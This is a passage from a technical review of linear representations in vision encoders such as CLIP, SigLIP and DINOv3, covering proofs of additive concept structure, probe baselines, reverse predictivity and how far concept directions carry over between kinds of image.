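With two concepts, the proof needs only four points. Let A be the encoder's output for a clean kitchen, B for a dirty kitchen, C for a clean carpet and D for a dirty carpet. Here both rules allow the same subsets, namely any three of the four points.

The proof uses the known result that, when a flat boundary can separate two groups, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the boundary with the widest margin. This boundary bisects the shortest line segment between the groups' convex hulls at a right angle. The classifier is scaled so that the nearest examples score +1 and −1.

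1. Train the dirt classifier without D. B is now the only dirty image, so it lies at the edge of the margin and scores +1. Leaving out the other images in turn gives D a score of +1 and A and C scores of −1. Stability makes all four classifiers the same, so in this one classifier both dirty images score +1 and both clean ones −1.
2. By the same argument, the classifier for room type gives both kitchens −1 and both carpets +1.
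3. Without D, the shortest line for dirt runs to B from some point P between A and C. Without C, it runs from A to some point Q between B and D. The classifier is the same, so the two lines have the same length and direction: B − P = Q − A, or P + Q = A + B.
4. A and B are kitchens, so their room-type scores add up to −2, and those of P and Q must too. Neither P nor Q can score below −1, because each lies between a kitchen and a carpet. Both therefore score exactly −1, which means that P is A and Q is B.
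5. The shortest line is therefore B − A. Leaving out A or B instead shows in the same way that it is also D − C, so dirt adds the same vector to kitchens and carpets.
6. A and C have the same dirt score, so the line between them is perpendicular to the dirt direction. The four points form a rectangle.

The table shows what the dirt classifier learns from three arrangements. Only the last is a rectangle. The first is the earlier example, in which dirt shifts the representations of kitchens and carpets in different directions.

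| Clean kitchen | Dirty kitchen | Clean carpet | Dirty carpet | Left out of training | Learned rule for "dirty" | Verdict on the image left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 3) | Dirty carpet | First number above 2.5 | Clean (wrong) |
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | Clean carpet | First number above 0.5 | Dirty (wrong) |
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 2) | Any one | First number above 0.5 | Correct |

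In the second arrangement, dirt adds (1, 0) to the representations of both kitchens and carpets, so adding one steering vector would turn the representation of every clean image into exactly that of its dirty counterpart. The classifier fails because the change from kitchen to carpet is not perpendicular to the change from clean to dirty. Learning a concept reliably from a few combinations therefore places stricter requirements on an encoder than steering does.

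### How many concepts fit

Divisibility alone requires the output vector to have at least k dimensions if linear classifiers are to identify k two-valued concepts correctly in every combination. Each concept contributes one flat boundary, and the boundaries must divide the space into at least 2^k regions, one per combination. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so two dimensions are too few for the eight combinations of three concepts.

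The bound doesn't depend on how many values each concept has, because an encoder could represent twenty sizes as twenty points along one line. The bound also holds for any encoder with accurate linear classifiers, whether or not its output is a sum of concept vectors. A vector of 768 numbers can therefore support at most 768 concepts that combine freely. An encoder can have directions for more concepts than that, but linear classifiers will then misclassify some combinations.

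Uselis and colleagues also consider a stricter condition, in which each classifier must give one fixed score whenever its value is present and another whenever it is absent. They show that k concepts with n values each then need at least 1 + k(n − 1) dimensions. For ten concepts with twenty values each, the minimum rises from 10 dimensions to 191.

### From ideal encoders to real ones

The proposition describes an encoder that generalises perfectly, but does not show that training produces one. Real encoders often fail on unusual combinations, and the team's measurements on CLIP, SigLIP and DINO found the predicted structure only in part. These results are compatible with the proposition, which implies that if dirt has different directions in kitchens and carpets, a classifier trained on some permitted subset will make mistakes or disagree with another. But the proposition has no approximate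 version, so an encoder whose classifiers get 95% of new combinations right might be nearly additive or far from it.

Most of the argument depends on stability, the requirement that classifiers agree on every probability, which Uselis and colleagues call an idealisation. Without it, they can arrange points in a plane so that flat boundaries separate every value of two concepts perfectly, yet no sum of concept vectors reproduces the points. Adding more values per concept doesn't remove such cases. The proof therefore gives no reason to expect additive linearity if classifiers are only required to be accurate.

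The setting also differs from ordinary use. Uselis and colleagues keep the encoder fixed and retrain the classifiers on many subsets, whereas in practice the encoder itself is trained once, on one dataset. A CLIP user may take the weight vectors from the text encoder instead of training a classifier. The proof covers only concepts with two values. For concepts with more, such as colour, the team tested the natural extension of the formula on real encoders but did not prove it.

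### The restriction to the last layer

All these theorems concern the vector that a dot product or a linear classifier acts on. For Zimmermann and colleagues, this is the encoder's final output. But Reizinger and colleagues point out that people who use contrastive encoders often discard the last few layers because earlier ones work better. The theorem for supervised training covers the vector just before the classifier, which people do use. Uselis and colleagues count any non-linear layers before the linear readout as part of the encoder, so their result also applies to the encoder's final output.

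The explanation for language models has the same restriction. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) treat each word as a combination of two-valued concepts. The preceding text fixes some of these concepts and leaves others open. Like Park and colleagues, they start from the log-odds of "queen" over "king", which equal the dot product of the text's vector λ with the difference between the two word vectors. Suppose the odds of female to male are the same for monarchs as for other people in every text that leaves gender open. Then "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" have the same dot product with the λ of every such text, so the two differences agree in all the directions these vectors span.

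Jiang and colleagues' second argument holds without equal odds. A text that fixes gender makes one word of each pair almost impossible, so the dot products must keep growing during training. If the text vectors are held fixed, gradient descent moves every difference toward the same widest-margin direction, which depends on the texts and not on the word pair. They proved this for a simplified part of the training problem. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine similarity between differences for the same concept was at least 0.97.

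Jiang and colleagues' argument and the proof by Uselis and colleagues both use the widest-margin property. The first gives a reason why training itself creates shared directions, while the second shows what perfect generalisation would require. Jiang and colleagues also assume that every combination of concepts has its own word. Image labels rarely cover combinations this fully. For example, a dataset may have a class for zebras but none for zebras without stripes. Jiang and colleagues expect their ideas to extend to computer vision but do not work out that case.

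Lee and colleagues warn that these proofs do not justify claims about intermediate layers, where steering is usually applied. For example, suppose that halfway through a network the clean and dirty kitchens are at (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the clean and dirty carpets are at (1, 1) and (0, 1). Dirt moves kitchens to the right and carpets to the left, so adding (1, 0) makes a clean kitchen dirty but moves a clean carpet further from a dirty one. A later MLP could rearrange the four points into a rectangle in which dirt moves both in the same direction, and the final output would then satisfy every theorem above.

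*How are linear representations learned?* is an exception, because it also makes predictions about earlier layers. It follows two concepts, shape and colour, through training and tracks the cosine between the shape direction in red images and in blue ones. In a linear network, which has no non-linear steps, this cosine changes steadily with depth. If it is 0 in the raw images and 0.9 in the last layer, the paper's formula gives about 0.63 halfway through. At that depth, a shape vector taken from red images would be of little help on blue ones, since applying it at full strength would leave the activation at 86% of its original distance from the target.

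The final alignment depends on the images and the training target. A linear network ends with a cosine of 1 if the target specifies shape and colour independently, for example with separate labels, but the cosine stays below 1 when the effect of shape depends on colour in both the images and the target. Common non-linear functions never strengthen a positive alignment and usually weaken it, though the proof covers only very wide networks with one hidden layer and no attention.

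The researchers checked these predictions on DINOv3, a recent member of the DINO family, using rendered pictures of simple shapes. Alignment rose with depth in a 24-layer vision transformer. In every layer, removing the non-linear function from the MLP just before the point of measurement either raised alignment or left it unchanged. These results directly support the theory in a vision transformer, but only for the shape of simple rendered objects.

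## What linear probes show about vision transformers

Linear probes recover object classes, distances, ages, crowd sizes and even camera settings from the activations of frozen vision transformers. The theorems on contrastive and supervised training predict such linear readouts at the last layer. But a probe can also succeed on a network that never learned the property, so the probe's score means little without a baseline.

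### Objects, depth and viewpoint

*DINOv3* (2025) reports probes on the 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 encoder. A linear classifier on the class token assigns the correct ImageNet class to 88.4% of validation images, compared with 89.1% for SigLIP 2, the caption-trained successor to SigLIP.

Linear probes on patch tokens are much more accurate with DINOv3 than with SigLIP 2. When a linear classifier labels each region of a photograph with an object category, its regions overlap the true ones by an average of 55.9% with DINOv3 and 42.7% with SigLIP 2. The best purpose-built systems reach 63.0%. When a linear probe estimates distance in indoor scenes, its typical error is 0.31 metres with DINOv3 and 0.49 metres with SigLIP 2.

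Part of a linear probe's accuracy may not depend on the transformer's training, because a patch's position in the image is a clue to its distance. In *From Edges to Depth* (2026), a linear probe at layer 8 of a 12-layer vision transformer misjudged depth by 0.88 metres on average, compared with about 1.07 metres when the transformer had random weights. A small neural network used as a probe, with 257 times as many parameters, did slightly worse, at 0.92 metres. The paper concludes that depth information is mainly linear, though the larger probe may have had too little data.

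*Beyond the Training Cameras* (Ding, 2026) used a stricter baseline. Its rendered scenes show a red and a blue sphere whose centres stay at the same pixels while the camera moves around them, so the viewing direction can't be inferred from their positions in the image. The probe predicts the cosine and sine of the viewing angle from the patch tokens on the spheres. On new scenes, the average error was between 2.4 and 3.0 degrees for DINOv2, a masked autoencoder, CLIP and SigLIP, compared with 90 degrees for guessing.

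A small neural network that received only measurements of the spheres and their shadows did nearly as well as the probes, with an error of 3.6 degrees, so the probes might have relied on the same few measurements. Ding then tested camera positions outside the range used to fit the probes. The four encoders' errors rose to between 6 and 8 degrees, while the small network's error rose to 63 degrees. The encoders' activations must therefore contain more information about direction than those measurements do. The result held for spheres but not for scanned household objects, where each pair of objects needed its own probe.

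### Ordered attributes

Steering usually aims to change how much of something an image has, so it matters whether activations order images by degree. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, call an encoder f rankable for an attribute A if some direction v puts all images in the right order:

v · f(x₁) ≥ v · f(x₂) whenever A(x₁) ≥ A(x₂)

The study fits v by linear regression and uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order and about 0 for a random one, to measure how well v orders new images. It covers nine datasets and seven encoders, three of which are vision transformers. It compares each linear result with three others: the same regression on an untrained encoder, a two-layer neural network on the trained encoder's output, and a version of the encoder retrained for the task.

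| Attribute (dataset) | Untrained | Linear | Non-linear | Retrained | DINOv2, linear | CLIP ViT-B/32, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (Adience) | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Crowd size (UCF-QNRF) | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Beauty of the photograph (AVA) | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Decade of the photograph (HCI) | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
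| Head tilted up or down (Kinect) | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Head turned left or right (Kinect) | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Head tilted sideways (Kinect) | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.02 |

The first four columns of numbers are averages over all seven encoders. For age, crowd size, beauty and decade, the non-linear network adds little, so most of the recoverable ordering lies along one direction. The exceptions are head turns and sideways tilts, which retrained encoders order well. The photographs therefore contain the information, but most of the original encoders don't make it available in their output. Sonthalia and colleagues suspect that encoders order an attribute well only if it varies widely in the training images.

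For heads tilted up or down, DINOv2 scores 0.72 with a linear readout and 0.99 with a non-linear one. The information is present but not linear, which the averages don't show.

Rank correlation also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. If faces aged 20, 30 and 40 had scores of 1, 2 and 10, the rank correlation would be perfect, but a steering vector that added ten years to the youngest face would add far less than ten to the next. Scores can therefore rank faces correctly even when additive linearity fails.

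Two photographs can be enough to find a usable direction for age. Subtracting the activation of a very young face from that of a very old one, which is the difference in means with one image per group, gave a rank correlation of about 0.75 on Adience. Regression on equally few labelled faces gave almost no correlation. For CLIP encoders, the difference between two text prompts did worse than regression on images, even after a search over 100 prompt pairs. The text difference reached 0.78 for age on Adience and 0.45 for the decade, while regression reached 0.92 and 0.79.

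Directions transferred only partly between datasets. An age direction learned from Adience ranked faces in UTKFace by age with a correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.81 for a direction learned from UTKFace itself. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.36. Some directions also ranked images by other attributes. The beauty direction learned from AVA ranked street scenes by crowd size slightly better (0.49) than it ranked a second set of photographs by beauty (0.45).

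### Camera traces

Probes also find properties that nobody meant the encoder to learn. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) trained linear classifiers on 47 frozen encoders to detect how an image had been processed. On some caption-trained encoders, the classifiers distinguished six levels of JPEG compression with more than 80% accuracy. With 95% of each photograph masked to limit clues from its subject, classifiers on every caption-trained encoder still identified the camera's manufacturer, out of nine, more than 20% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

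In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) traced this sensitivity to the training data, where certain subjects tend to come with certain cameras or file settings. They recompressed ImageNet images so that each had a chosen probability of getting the JPEG setting assigned to its class, then trained a convolutional network on them. When setting and class were unrelated, a probe could barely detect the setting. The probe became more accurate as the correlation grew, and the network also became more sensitive to resizing and camera make, which the team hadn't manipulated.

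Concept directions computed from collected photographs can also capture unrelated differences between the photographs. If the photos of dirty kitchens come from phones and those of clean kitchens come from estate agents' cameras, the difference in means will contain a camera component as well as dirt.

### Relations between patches

Some properties belong to a pair of patches, such as whether both lie on the same object. A linear probe can't express this relation because it gives each patch a score and adds the two. If dog patches score a and cat patches score b, two dog patches total 2a, two cat patches total 2b, and one of each totals a + b. The mixed total is the average of the other two, so no threshold can separate the mixed pair from both matching pairs.

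Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, therefore used a probe that applies a linear map to two patches' activations and then multiplies the results. Its accuracy at classifying whether two patches belong to the same object was 90.2% in DINOv2-Large, 82.9% in CLIP and only 76.3% in a masked autoencoder. Always answering "different" would give 72.6%. The linear probe's failure on this task is compatible with linear structure in each patch, since the better probe also begins with a linear map.

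Probes on the whole image also do worse when a picture contains several objects. Kutluozen and colleagues used a probe to recover the geometry of a single cartoon face almost perfectly from DINOv3. When the picture had two faces, the probe explained less than about 45% of the variance in each attribute.

### Why random features are enough

The random network that gave near-perfect probes is an instance of a general result. Call any fixed function of the image with randomly drawn settings a random feature, for example a wave with a random frequency. Many smooth properties z can be written as an average over all such features ψ, each multiplied by a suitable weight β:

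z(x) = average of β(ω) ψ(x, ω) over all settings ω

A random network with d features contains a sample of d settings. A probe with weights β(ω)/d computes the average over that sample, and like an opinion poll, it gets closer to the true average as the sample grows:

expected squared error ≤ K²R² / d

K is the largest size of any feature, and R measures how large the probe's weights must be, and is larger for less smooth properties. If K = 1 and R = 3, the bound is 0.01 with 900 features. Only the probe's weights, not the features, depend on z.

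The result describes what happens as d grows, so it doesn't show whether the 768 dimensions of a typical vision transformer are enough. Kutluozen and colleagues tested this and proposed measurements that can distinguish a random expansion from a simpler arrangement.

### Reverse predictivity, spectral concentration and transfer

The simpler arrangement is one in which a chosen set of factors, such as the positions of objects, accounts for most of the variation in the activations:

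f(x) = μ + W z(x) + ε(x)

Here μ is a fixed vector, W is a matrix with one column per factor, and ε is a remainder that is uncorrelated with the factors and has little variance. Kutluozen and colleagues call this a linear world model. It requires much more than a successful probe, because a probe can succeed even when the factors occupy only a small part of the activation.

**Reverse predictivity** swaps the roles of activation and factor. Instead of predicting the factors from the activation, a linear regression predicts the whole activation from the factors. With f̂ as the prediction and f̄ as the average activation,

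R²_rev = 1 − (mean of ‖f − f̂‖²) / (mean of ‖f − f̄‖²)

Suppose an activation consists of two factors and eight other numbers uncorrelated with them, all ten with equal variance. A probe can recover both factors perfectly, but the factors explain only 2/10 of the activation's variance, so R²_rev is 0.2.

A few factors can't explain everything in an activation that varies in many directions. Predictions from r factors vary along at most r directions, so they can't capture more variance than the r leading principal components do. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances of the components from largest to smallest, the ceiling is

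C = (λ₁ + … + λ_r) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

In the example of ten equal variances, the ceiling is also 0.2, so the two factors account for as much of the variance as any two factors could. Dividing R²_rev by C makes encoders with different spreads comparable.

**Spectral concentration** measures whether the leading directions themselves follow the factors. For each of the first r principal components, let R²ᵢ be the share of its variance that the factors explain linearly. The score is the plain average, so a large component counts no more than a small one:

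SC = (R²₁ + … + R²_r) / r

**Transfer** measures whether a probe trained on one visual style can predict the same underlying factors in another. Each style's average activation is subtracted first. A high correlation between the predicted and true factors means that the probe's directions carry over to the other style.

Low scores rule out a linear world model of the chosen factors, while high scores don't prove one.

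Kutluozen and colleagues first checked the measurements in the simulation that the random network comes from, where the factors are two known numbers. They compared the random network with copies trained to output those numbers. At a width of 1,024, probes recovered the factors perfectly from every network. Reverse predictivity was about 0.2 for the random network, 0.78 after ordinary training, and 0.99 after training with weight decay, which penalises large weights. Reading a factor from a direction with little variance takes a large weight, so the penalty pushes the factors into the directions of greatest variance. Spectral concentration separated the networks less clearly, since even the random network scored 0.71 at this width.

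### SVG-World

To apply the measurements to real encoders, Kutluozen and colleagues built SVG-World, a set of simple drawings. Each scene contains four people and two animals, and each figure's horizontal position and depth vary, giving twelve factors. The same layouts appear in two styles with 10,000 images each: AquaWorld, with a dolphin and a turtle, and WestWorld, with two horses. The main encoder was DINOv3-B/16, and the control was the same architecture with random weights.

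| Measurement | DINOv3-B/16 | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in positions that a probe explains | 88% | 33% |
| Variance in activations that positions explain (R²_rev) | 18% | 2% |
| Share of the ceiling (AquaWorld) | 35% | 5% |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Probe correlation within a style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Probe correlation between styles | 0.65 | 0.23 |

The first four rows use the class token, and the last two use the average of the patch tokens. The probe's 33% on the network with random weights is lower than a linear probe can achieve, because that network's activations vary less and a fixed penalty on the probe's weights therefore restricts it more. With a tuned penalty, the probe reached 66% on the random network and 91% on DINOv3. Most of the remaining gap between the two came from the small animals.

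Reverse predictivity separates the two networks more sharply, but DINOv3 is still far from a linear world model. Over 80% of the variance in its class token has no linear relation to the positions, even though a probe recovers the positions well. Some of that variance presumably reflects other things in the drawings, such as skin colour and the direction people face.

A linear probe on the raw pixels of images shrunk to 32 by 32 explained 99.5% of the variance in positions, and the positions explained 17% of the variance in the pixels, or 42% of the ceiling. DINOv3 therefore does no better than raw pixels on these measures, although it does better than a network with random weights.

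Pixels that change with the style are less likely to produce transfer between styles, and Kutluozen and colleagues regard such transfer as the strongest sign of learned structure. DINOv3's lead over random weights was about the same between styles (0.42) as within one (0.41). Judging by the scores, though, the directions transfer only partly. The lead was also much smaller with CLIP's class token, where the trained network scored 0.34 between styles and the random one 0.31.

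Within the DINOv3 family, higher probe accuracy went with lower reverse predictivity. From the Small model to the Large one, probes explained more of the variance in positions (91%, up from 86%), while positions explained less of the variance in activations (17%, down from 26%). A larger model has room to represent more things, so any one set of factors may account for a smaller share of the variance. Similarly, in Ding's results, probes read viewing direction slightly more accurately from the masked autoencoder than from DINOv2, but direction explained 53% of the relevant variance in the masked autoencoder's activations, compared with 69% in DINOv2's.

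### Photographs and simpler images

For 20,000 celebrity photographs from the CelebA collection, the factors were 40 yes-or-no attributes. DINOv3 and CLIP reached 28–36% of the ceiling, compared with 7–11% for random weights. These results are close to those on SVG-World. Probes explained only about 40% of the variance in the attributes, so the attributes are harder to read than positions in a drawing.

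Three standard collections of simple rendered objects gave mixed results. On dSprites, which shows single white shapes, the probe on DINOv3 explained more variance than the probe on a random network (42% against 16%), but DINOv3 had much lower reverse predictivity (0.09 against 0.61). A shape's position and size determine most of the pixels in such images, so they also largely determine the activations of a random network if those activations stay close to the pixels. High reverse predictivity can therefore come from simple images rather than from learning.

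### What low scores miss

A low reverse predictivity score shows only that the chosen factors don't dominate the variance. For example, a concept that appears in one image in a thousand and always adds the same vector of length 1 contributes a variance of only about 0.001. It would be perfectly additive and easy to steer, but it would barely affect the score. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest sparse autoencoders and transfer tests for such rare concepts.

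Curved codes also score low when the factor is described with the wrong numbers. Suppose an activation consists of exactly the cosine and sine of an angle, with all angles equally common. A linear fit that uses the angle as one number from −180 to 180 degrees explains only about 30% of the variance, while one that uses its cosine and sine explains 100%. In real comparisons, changing the numerical description of the factors reversed whether the trained or the random network scored higher for two of six pairs of encoder and benchmark.

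A low probe score doesn't rule out a linear code. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) distinguish representing concepts linearly from making them linearly accessible. A network can do the first without the second when it packs more concepts into an activation than the activation has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Suppose three concepts have the vectors (1, 1), (1, 0) and (1, −1), and only one is present at a time. Every activation is an exact sum of concept vectors, but (1, 0) lies midway between the other two, so no flat boundary separates it from both. A method that looks for the fewest concepts that add up to the activation finds the right one.

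Recovering concepts linearly takes more dimensions than recovering them non-linearly, and the gap grows quickly with the number of concepts present. If 100 out of a million possible concepts are active at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that non-linear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. The largest ordinary vision transformers use vectors with 1,280 dimensions, which is between the two estimates. These estimates assume suitably random concept vectors, and nobody knows how many concepts an image encoder holds.

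### An untested prediction about steering

Kutluozen and colleagues predict that if a representation scores low on these measurements, a steering direction from it will still work on images like those used to find it, but will work less well on new combinations of factors or after a change of style. They reason that a probe ignores other variation in the activation, but the model's later layers may respond to it. They ran no steering experiments, so this remains a hypothesis. One way to test it is to compare two DINOv3 models, since probes are more accurate on Large but reverse predictivity is higher for Small.

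## Whether a concept keeps one direction across kinds of image

A linear probe can recognise dirt in images of both kitchens and carpets even if dirt shifts the activations in a different direction for each. To find out whether the direction is the same, researchers have to compare the shifts directly. They began with captions, where it is easier to vary one concept at a time than in images.

### Sums of concept vectors in CLIP

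Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, tested whether CLIP's text encoder is additive. They took every combination of, for example, some colours and some objects, and computed a vector for each caption. Simple averages give the closest approximation by a sum of one vector per concept:

u₀ = average of all the caption vectors

u_red = (average of the vectors for "red" captions) − u₀

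u(red bike) ≈ u₀ + u_red + u_bike

Trager and colleagues call u_red and u_bike ideal words. Sums of ideal words can't fit every set of vectors. Ten colours and ten objects make 100 captions, but the sums for those captions span at most 19 dimensions.

The approximation worked about as well as the original vectors for labelling photographs. Each picture in MIT-States is labelled with one of 115 adjectives and one of 245 nouns, which make 28,175 possible captions. CLIP chose the right pair for 7.7% of the pictures using all these captions, and for 11.5% using only the 360 ideal words. On UT-Zappos, which contains pictures of shoes labelled by material and type, full captions did slightly better (12.4% against 10.8%).

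Some of this regularity may come from the wording, since "a red bike" and "a red house" share most of their text. Photographs have no shared text, and some combinations, such as blue dogs, rarely appear in them. *Not Only Text* (Berasi, Farina and colleagues, 2025) found the same structure in CLIP's image vectors after a change of coordinates.

CLIP's normalised vectors lie on a sphere, and adding displacements in a straight line generally leads off its surface. Berasi and colleagues therefore add them in a flat space that touches the sphere at the images' average point μ. This tangent space works like a map of the Earth centred on the North Pole, on which every place has its true direction and distance from the pole. If θ is the angle between μ and an image's vector u, the image's position on the map is

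Log(u) = θ (u − μ cos θ) / sin θ

Averaging the map positions for a concept gives that concept's vector. The vectors for a material and a shoe type, for example, are then added, and the total v is returned to the sphere:

Exp(v) = μ cos ‖v‖ + (v / ‖v‖) sin ‖v‖

Suppose μ is (0, 0, 1), "leather" is (0.5, 0, 0) on the map and "boots" is (0, 0.5, 0). Their sum is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which becomes (0.46, 0.46, 0.76) on the sphere.

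Additive structure is clearest in averages over several images. The Waterbirds dataset contains land birds and water birds on land and water backgrounds, and additive structure would place the four combinations at the corners of a parallelogram. Berasi and colleagues found that this shape emerged as they increased the number of images averaged per combination from 1 to 30. A steering vector has to work on individual images, where the structure is less clear.

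Berasi and colleagues also used the sums to label images. The table gives the accuracy of CLIP ViT-L/14 on combinations absent from the training images, at the setting that most favours them.

| Source of the label vectors | UT-Zappos | MIT-States |
|---|---|---|
| Captions | 45.7% | 45.3% |
| Images, added directly | 32.1% | 20.9% |
| Images, added on the map | 55.9% | 36.1% |

They conclude that image vectors are close to additive only if the addition accounts for the curvature of the sphere. But curvature alone may not explain such a large gap. In the example with leather boots, adding the two displacements directly gives (0.48, 0.48, 0.76), almost the same point but 1.5% further from the origin. CLIP picks the label with the largest dot product, so differences in the lengths of direct sums favour some labels over others, which may also make direct sums do worse.

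Averaging can also remove an unwanted association. CLIP often relies on the background to recognise a bird, and its accuracy on the worst of the four Waterbirds groups is 44.4%. Using "water bird" and "land bird" vectors, each averaged over both backgrounds, raised this to 86.4%. Ideal words computed from captions raised it to 64.6%.

### How much of an activation the sums explain

Uselis and colleagues proved that perfect generalisation to new combinations of concepts requires additive and perpendicular concept vectors. They also measured how closely CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models meet this requirement, using three image collections that vary several concepts independently: rendered animals in different settings, simple flat shapes, and photographs of real objects.

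They first kept only the directions that linear probes for the labelled concepts use, and rescaled these directions to have equal variance. They then recovered each concept's vectors by averaging, as Trager and colleagues did, and calculated how much of the activations' variance the sums of these vectors explain. Without rescaling, a single strong concept can dominate the result. In one of their constructed examples, the sums explain 99% of the variance even though the activation contains nothing about the second of two concepts. After rescaling, the sums explain 56%.

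In the trained encoders, the sums explained about 40–60% of the rescaled variance, compared with 12–42% in an encoder with random weights. A middling score is hard to interpret because it averages over directions. In the constructed example, the 56% score comes from one almost perfectly additive direction and one that is noise. A real encoder with a similar score might represent every concept imperfectly, or some concepts well and others not at all.

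The vectors of different concepts were close to perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine of 0.09–0.12. The encoder with random weights averaged 0.32, so training seems to separate the concepts. This weakens Golechha and colleagues' objection that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway. The trained encoder's concept vectors still overlap more than random directions, which have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03 in 768 dimensions.

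More additive encoders also generalised better. Uselis and colleagues trained probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on others. In all three collections, accuracy on the new combinations rose with the share of variance that the sums explain, and the encoder with random weights scored low on both. The pattern held when they varied the training share from 0.1% to 99.9% of the combinations. This is a correlation across existing models, so a generally better encoder might score higher on both measures.

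### Matching pictures across regimes

Each of those collections has a single visual style, so a high score doesn't show that a direction found in one style applies in another. Sonthalia and colleagues tested this in *Do vision models know that three is three?* with 46 image encoders and ten concept families. They divided the images for each concept into visually distinct groups called regimes. For the change from two to three, the regimes are handwritten digits, raised fingers, rendered spheres and drawn dots. For the change from clean to dirty, they include carpets, kitchens, pools and rooms.

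Two handwritten digits also differ in slant and thickness, so within each regime Sonthalia and colleagues build pairs that only approximately isolate the concept. They take equally many 2s and 3s, with activations e and e′, and choose the one-to-one pairing π with the smallest total distance:

minimise ‖e₁ − e′_π(1)‖ + ‖e₂ − e′_π(2)‖ + …

If distance reflects the other properties of the images, a thickly drawn 2 is paired with a thickly drawn 3. Each pair gives a displacement Δ, the activation for the 3 minus the activation for the 2.

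The average displacement equals the difference in means however well the images are matched, because every image is used exactly once. Better matches only bring the individual displacements closer to that average.

The direction-consistency score measures how well the displacements agree. Within a regime S, it compares each displacement with the average of the others, as Park and colleagues did with word pairs:

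DC(S) = average over k of cos(Δ_k, average of the other displacements in S)

Leaving out the displacement under test prevents it from agreeing with itself. Between regimes, the score compares the displacements in a target regime S′ with the average displacement in a source regime S:

DC(S, S′) = average over t of cos(Δ_t in S′, average displacement in S)

For the baseline, Sonthalia and colleagues replace the displacements under test with differences between random pairs of images, drawn from all the regimes for that concept. They count a common direction as detected if the score exceeds the baseline in a one-sided t-test with p below 0.05/m², where m is the number of regimes and dividing by m² corrects for the number of tests. The fragmentation score is the share of ordered pairs of different regimes in which the test detects no common direction. It ranges from 0, when the direction carries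 over between all regimes, to 1, when it carries over between none.

### Detection within and between regimes

Within regimes, 99.1% of 2,530 tests beat the baseline, compared with 52.2% of 13,984 tests between regimes. Sonthalia and colleagues call this fragmented linearity, meaning that an encoder has a direction for a concept in each regime, but the direction can differ between regimes.

| Change | Detected within regimes | Detected between regimes | Correlation between local and global scores (τ) |
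|---|---|---|---|
| Dog → horse | 100.0% | 99.3% | 0.89 |
| Young → old | 100.0% | 94.6% | 0.53 |
| Foggy → sunny | 99.6% | 85.5% | 0.77 |
| Ancient → modern | 100.0% | 81.7% | 0.57 |
| Bright → dark | 99.5% | 77.2% | 0.79 |
| Ripe → unripe | 100.0% | 68.5% | 0.38 |
| Clean → dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% | 0.59 |
| Two → three | 100.0% | 46.9% | 0.68 |
| Cooked → raw | 97.8% | 44.7% | 0.51 |
| Dry → wet | 97.8% | 18.3% | 0.52 |

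The test within a regime is easy to pass. The average displacement is a difference in means, so any consistent difference between the two groups of pictures, such as the camera used, will produce agreement. The tests between regimes are more informative because a difference unrelated to the concept is less likely to recur in every regime.

The overall figure of 52.2% gives more weight to concepts with many regimes, because a concept with ten regimes contributes 90 ordered pairs and one with two regimes contributes only 2. If each concept counts equally, the average is 67%.

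The directions for object identity and age carry over best. Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that this is because the visual evidence stays similar: a horse has much the same shape in a photograph and a sketch, and wrinkles indicate age on both faces and hands, but two spheres and a handwritten 2 look almost nothing alike. Sample size may also contribute, since the dog and horse groups have about 151 images each and the wet and dry groups have only 30. But the foggy and sunny groups also have 30 images each, and their direction carried over in 85.5% of tests.

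### How strong the shared directions are

A detected direction can beat the baseline and still be a poor match, as the cosines for five encoders show. Each concept in the table has four regimes, which give 12 ordered pairs of different regimes. The ranges between regimes include only the detected pairs.

| Encoder | Two → three, within | Two → three, between | Clean → dirty, within | Clean → dirty, between |
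|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-L/16 | 0.45–0.59 | 0.03–0.05 (4 of 12) | 0.20–0.52 | 0.05 (1 of 12) |
| DINOv3 | 0.47–0.61 | 0.08–0.12 (6 of 12) | 0.31–0.64 | 0.10–0.21 (5 of 12) |
| Masked autoencoder | 0.52–0.67 | 0.30–0.34 (2 of 12) | 0.28–0.69 | 0.16–0.61 (7 of 12) |
| CLIP | 0.51–0.74 | 0.08–0.29 (12 of 12) | 0.35–0.62 | 0.09–0.25 (11 of 12) |
| SigLIP | 0.65–0.86 | 0.17–0.54 (12 of 12) | 0.36–0.66 | 0.13–0.28 (11 of 12) |

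The supervised transformer has a fragmentation score of 0.67 for numerosity and 0.92 for cleanliness. CLIP scores 0 and 0.08, so by this measure it is barely fragmented. But the cosines between its directions for the same concept in different regimes are at most 0.29.

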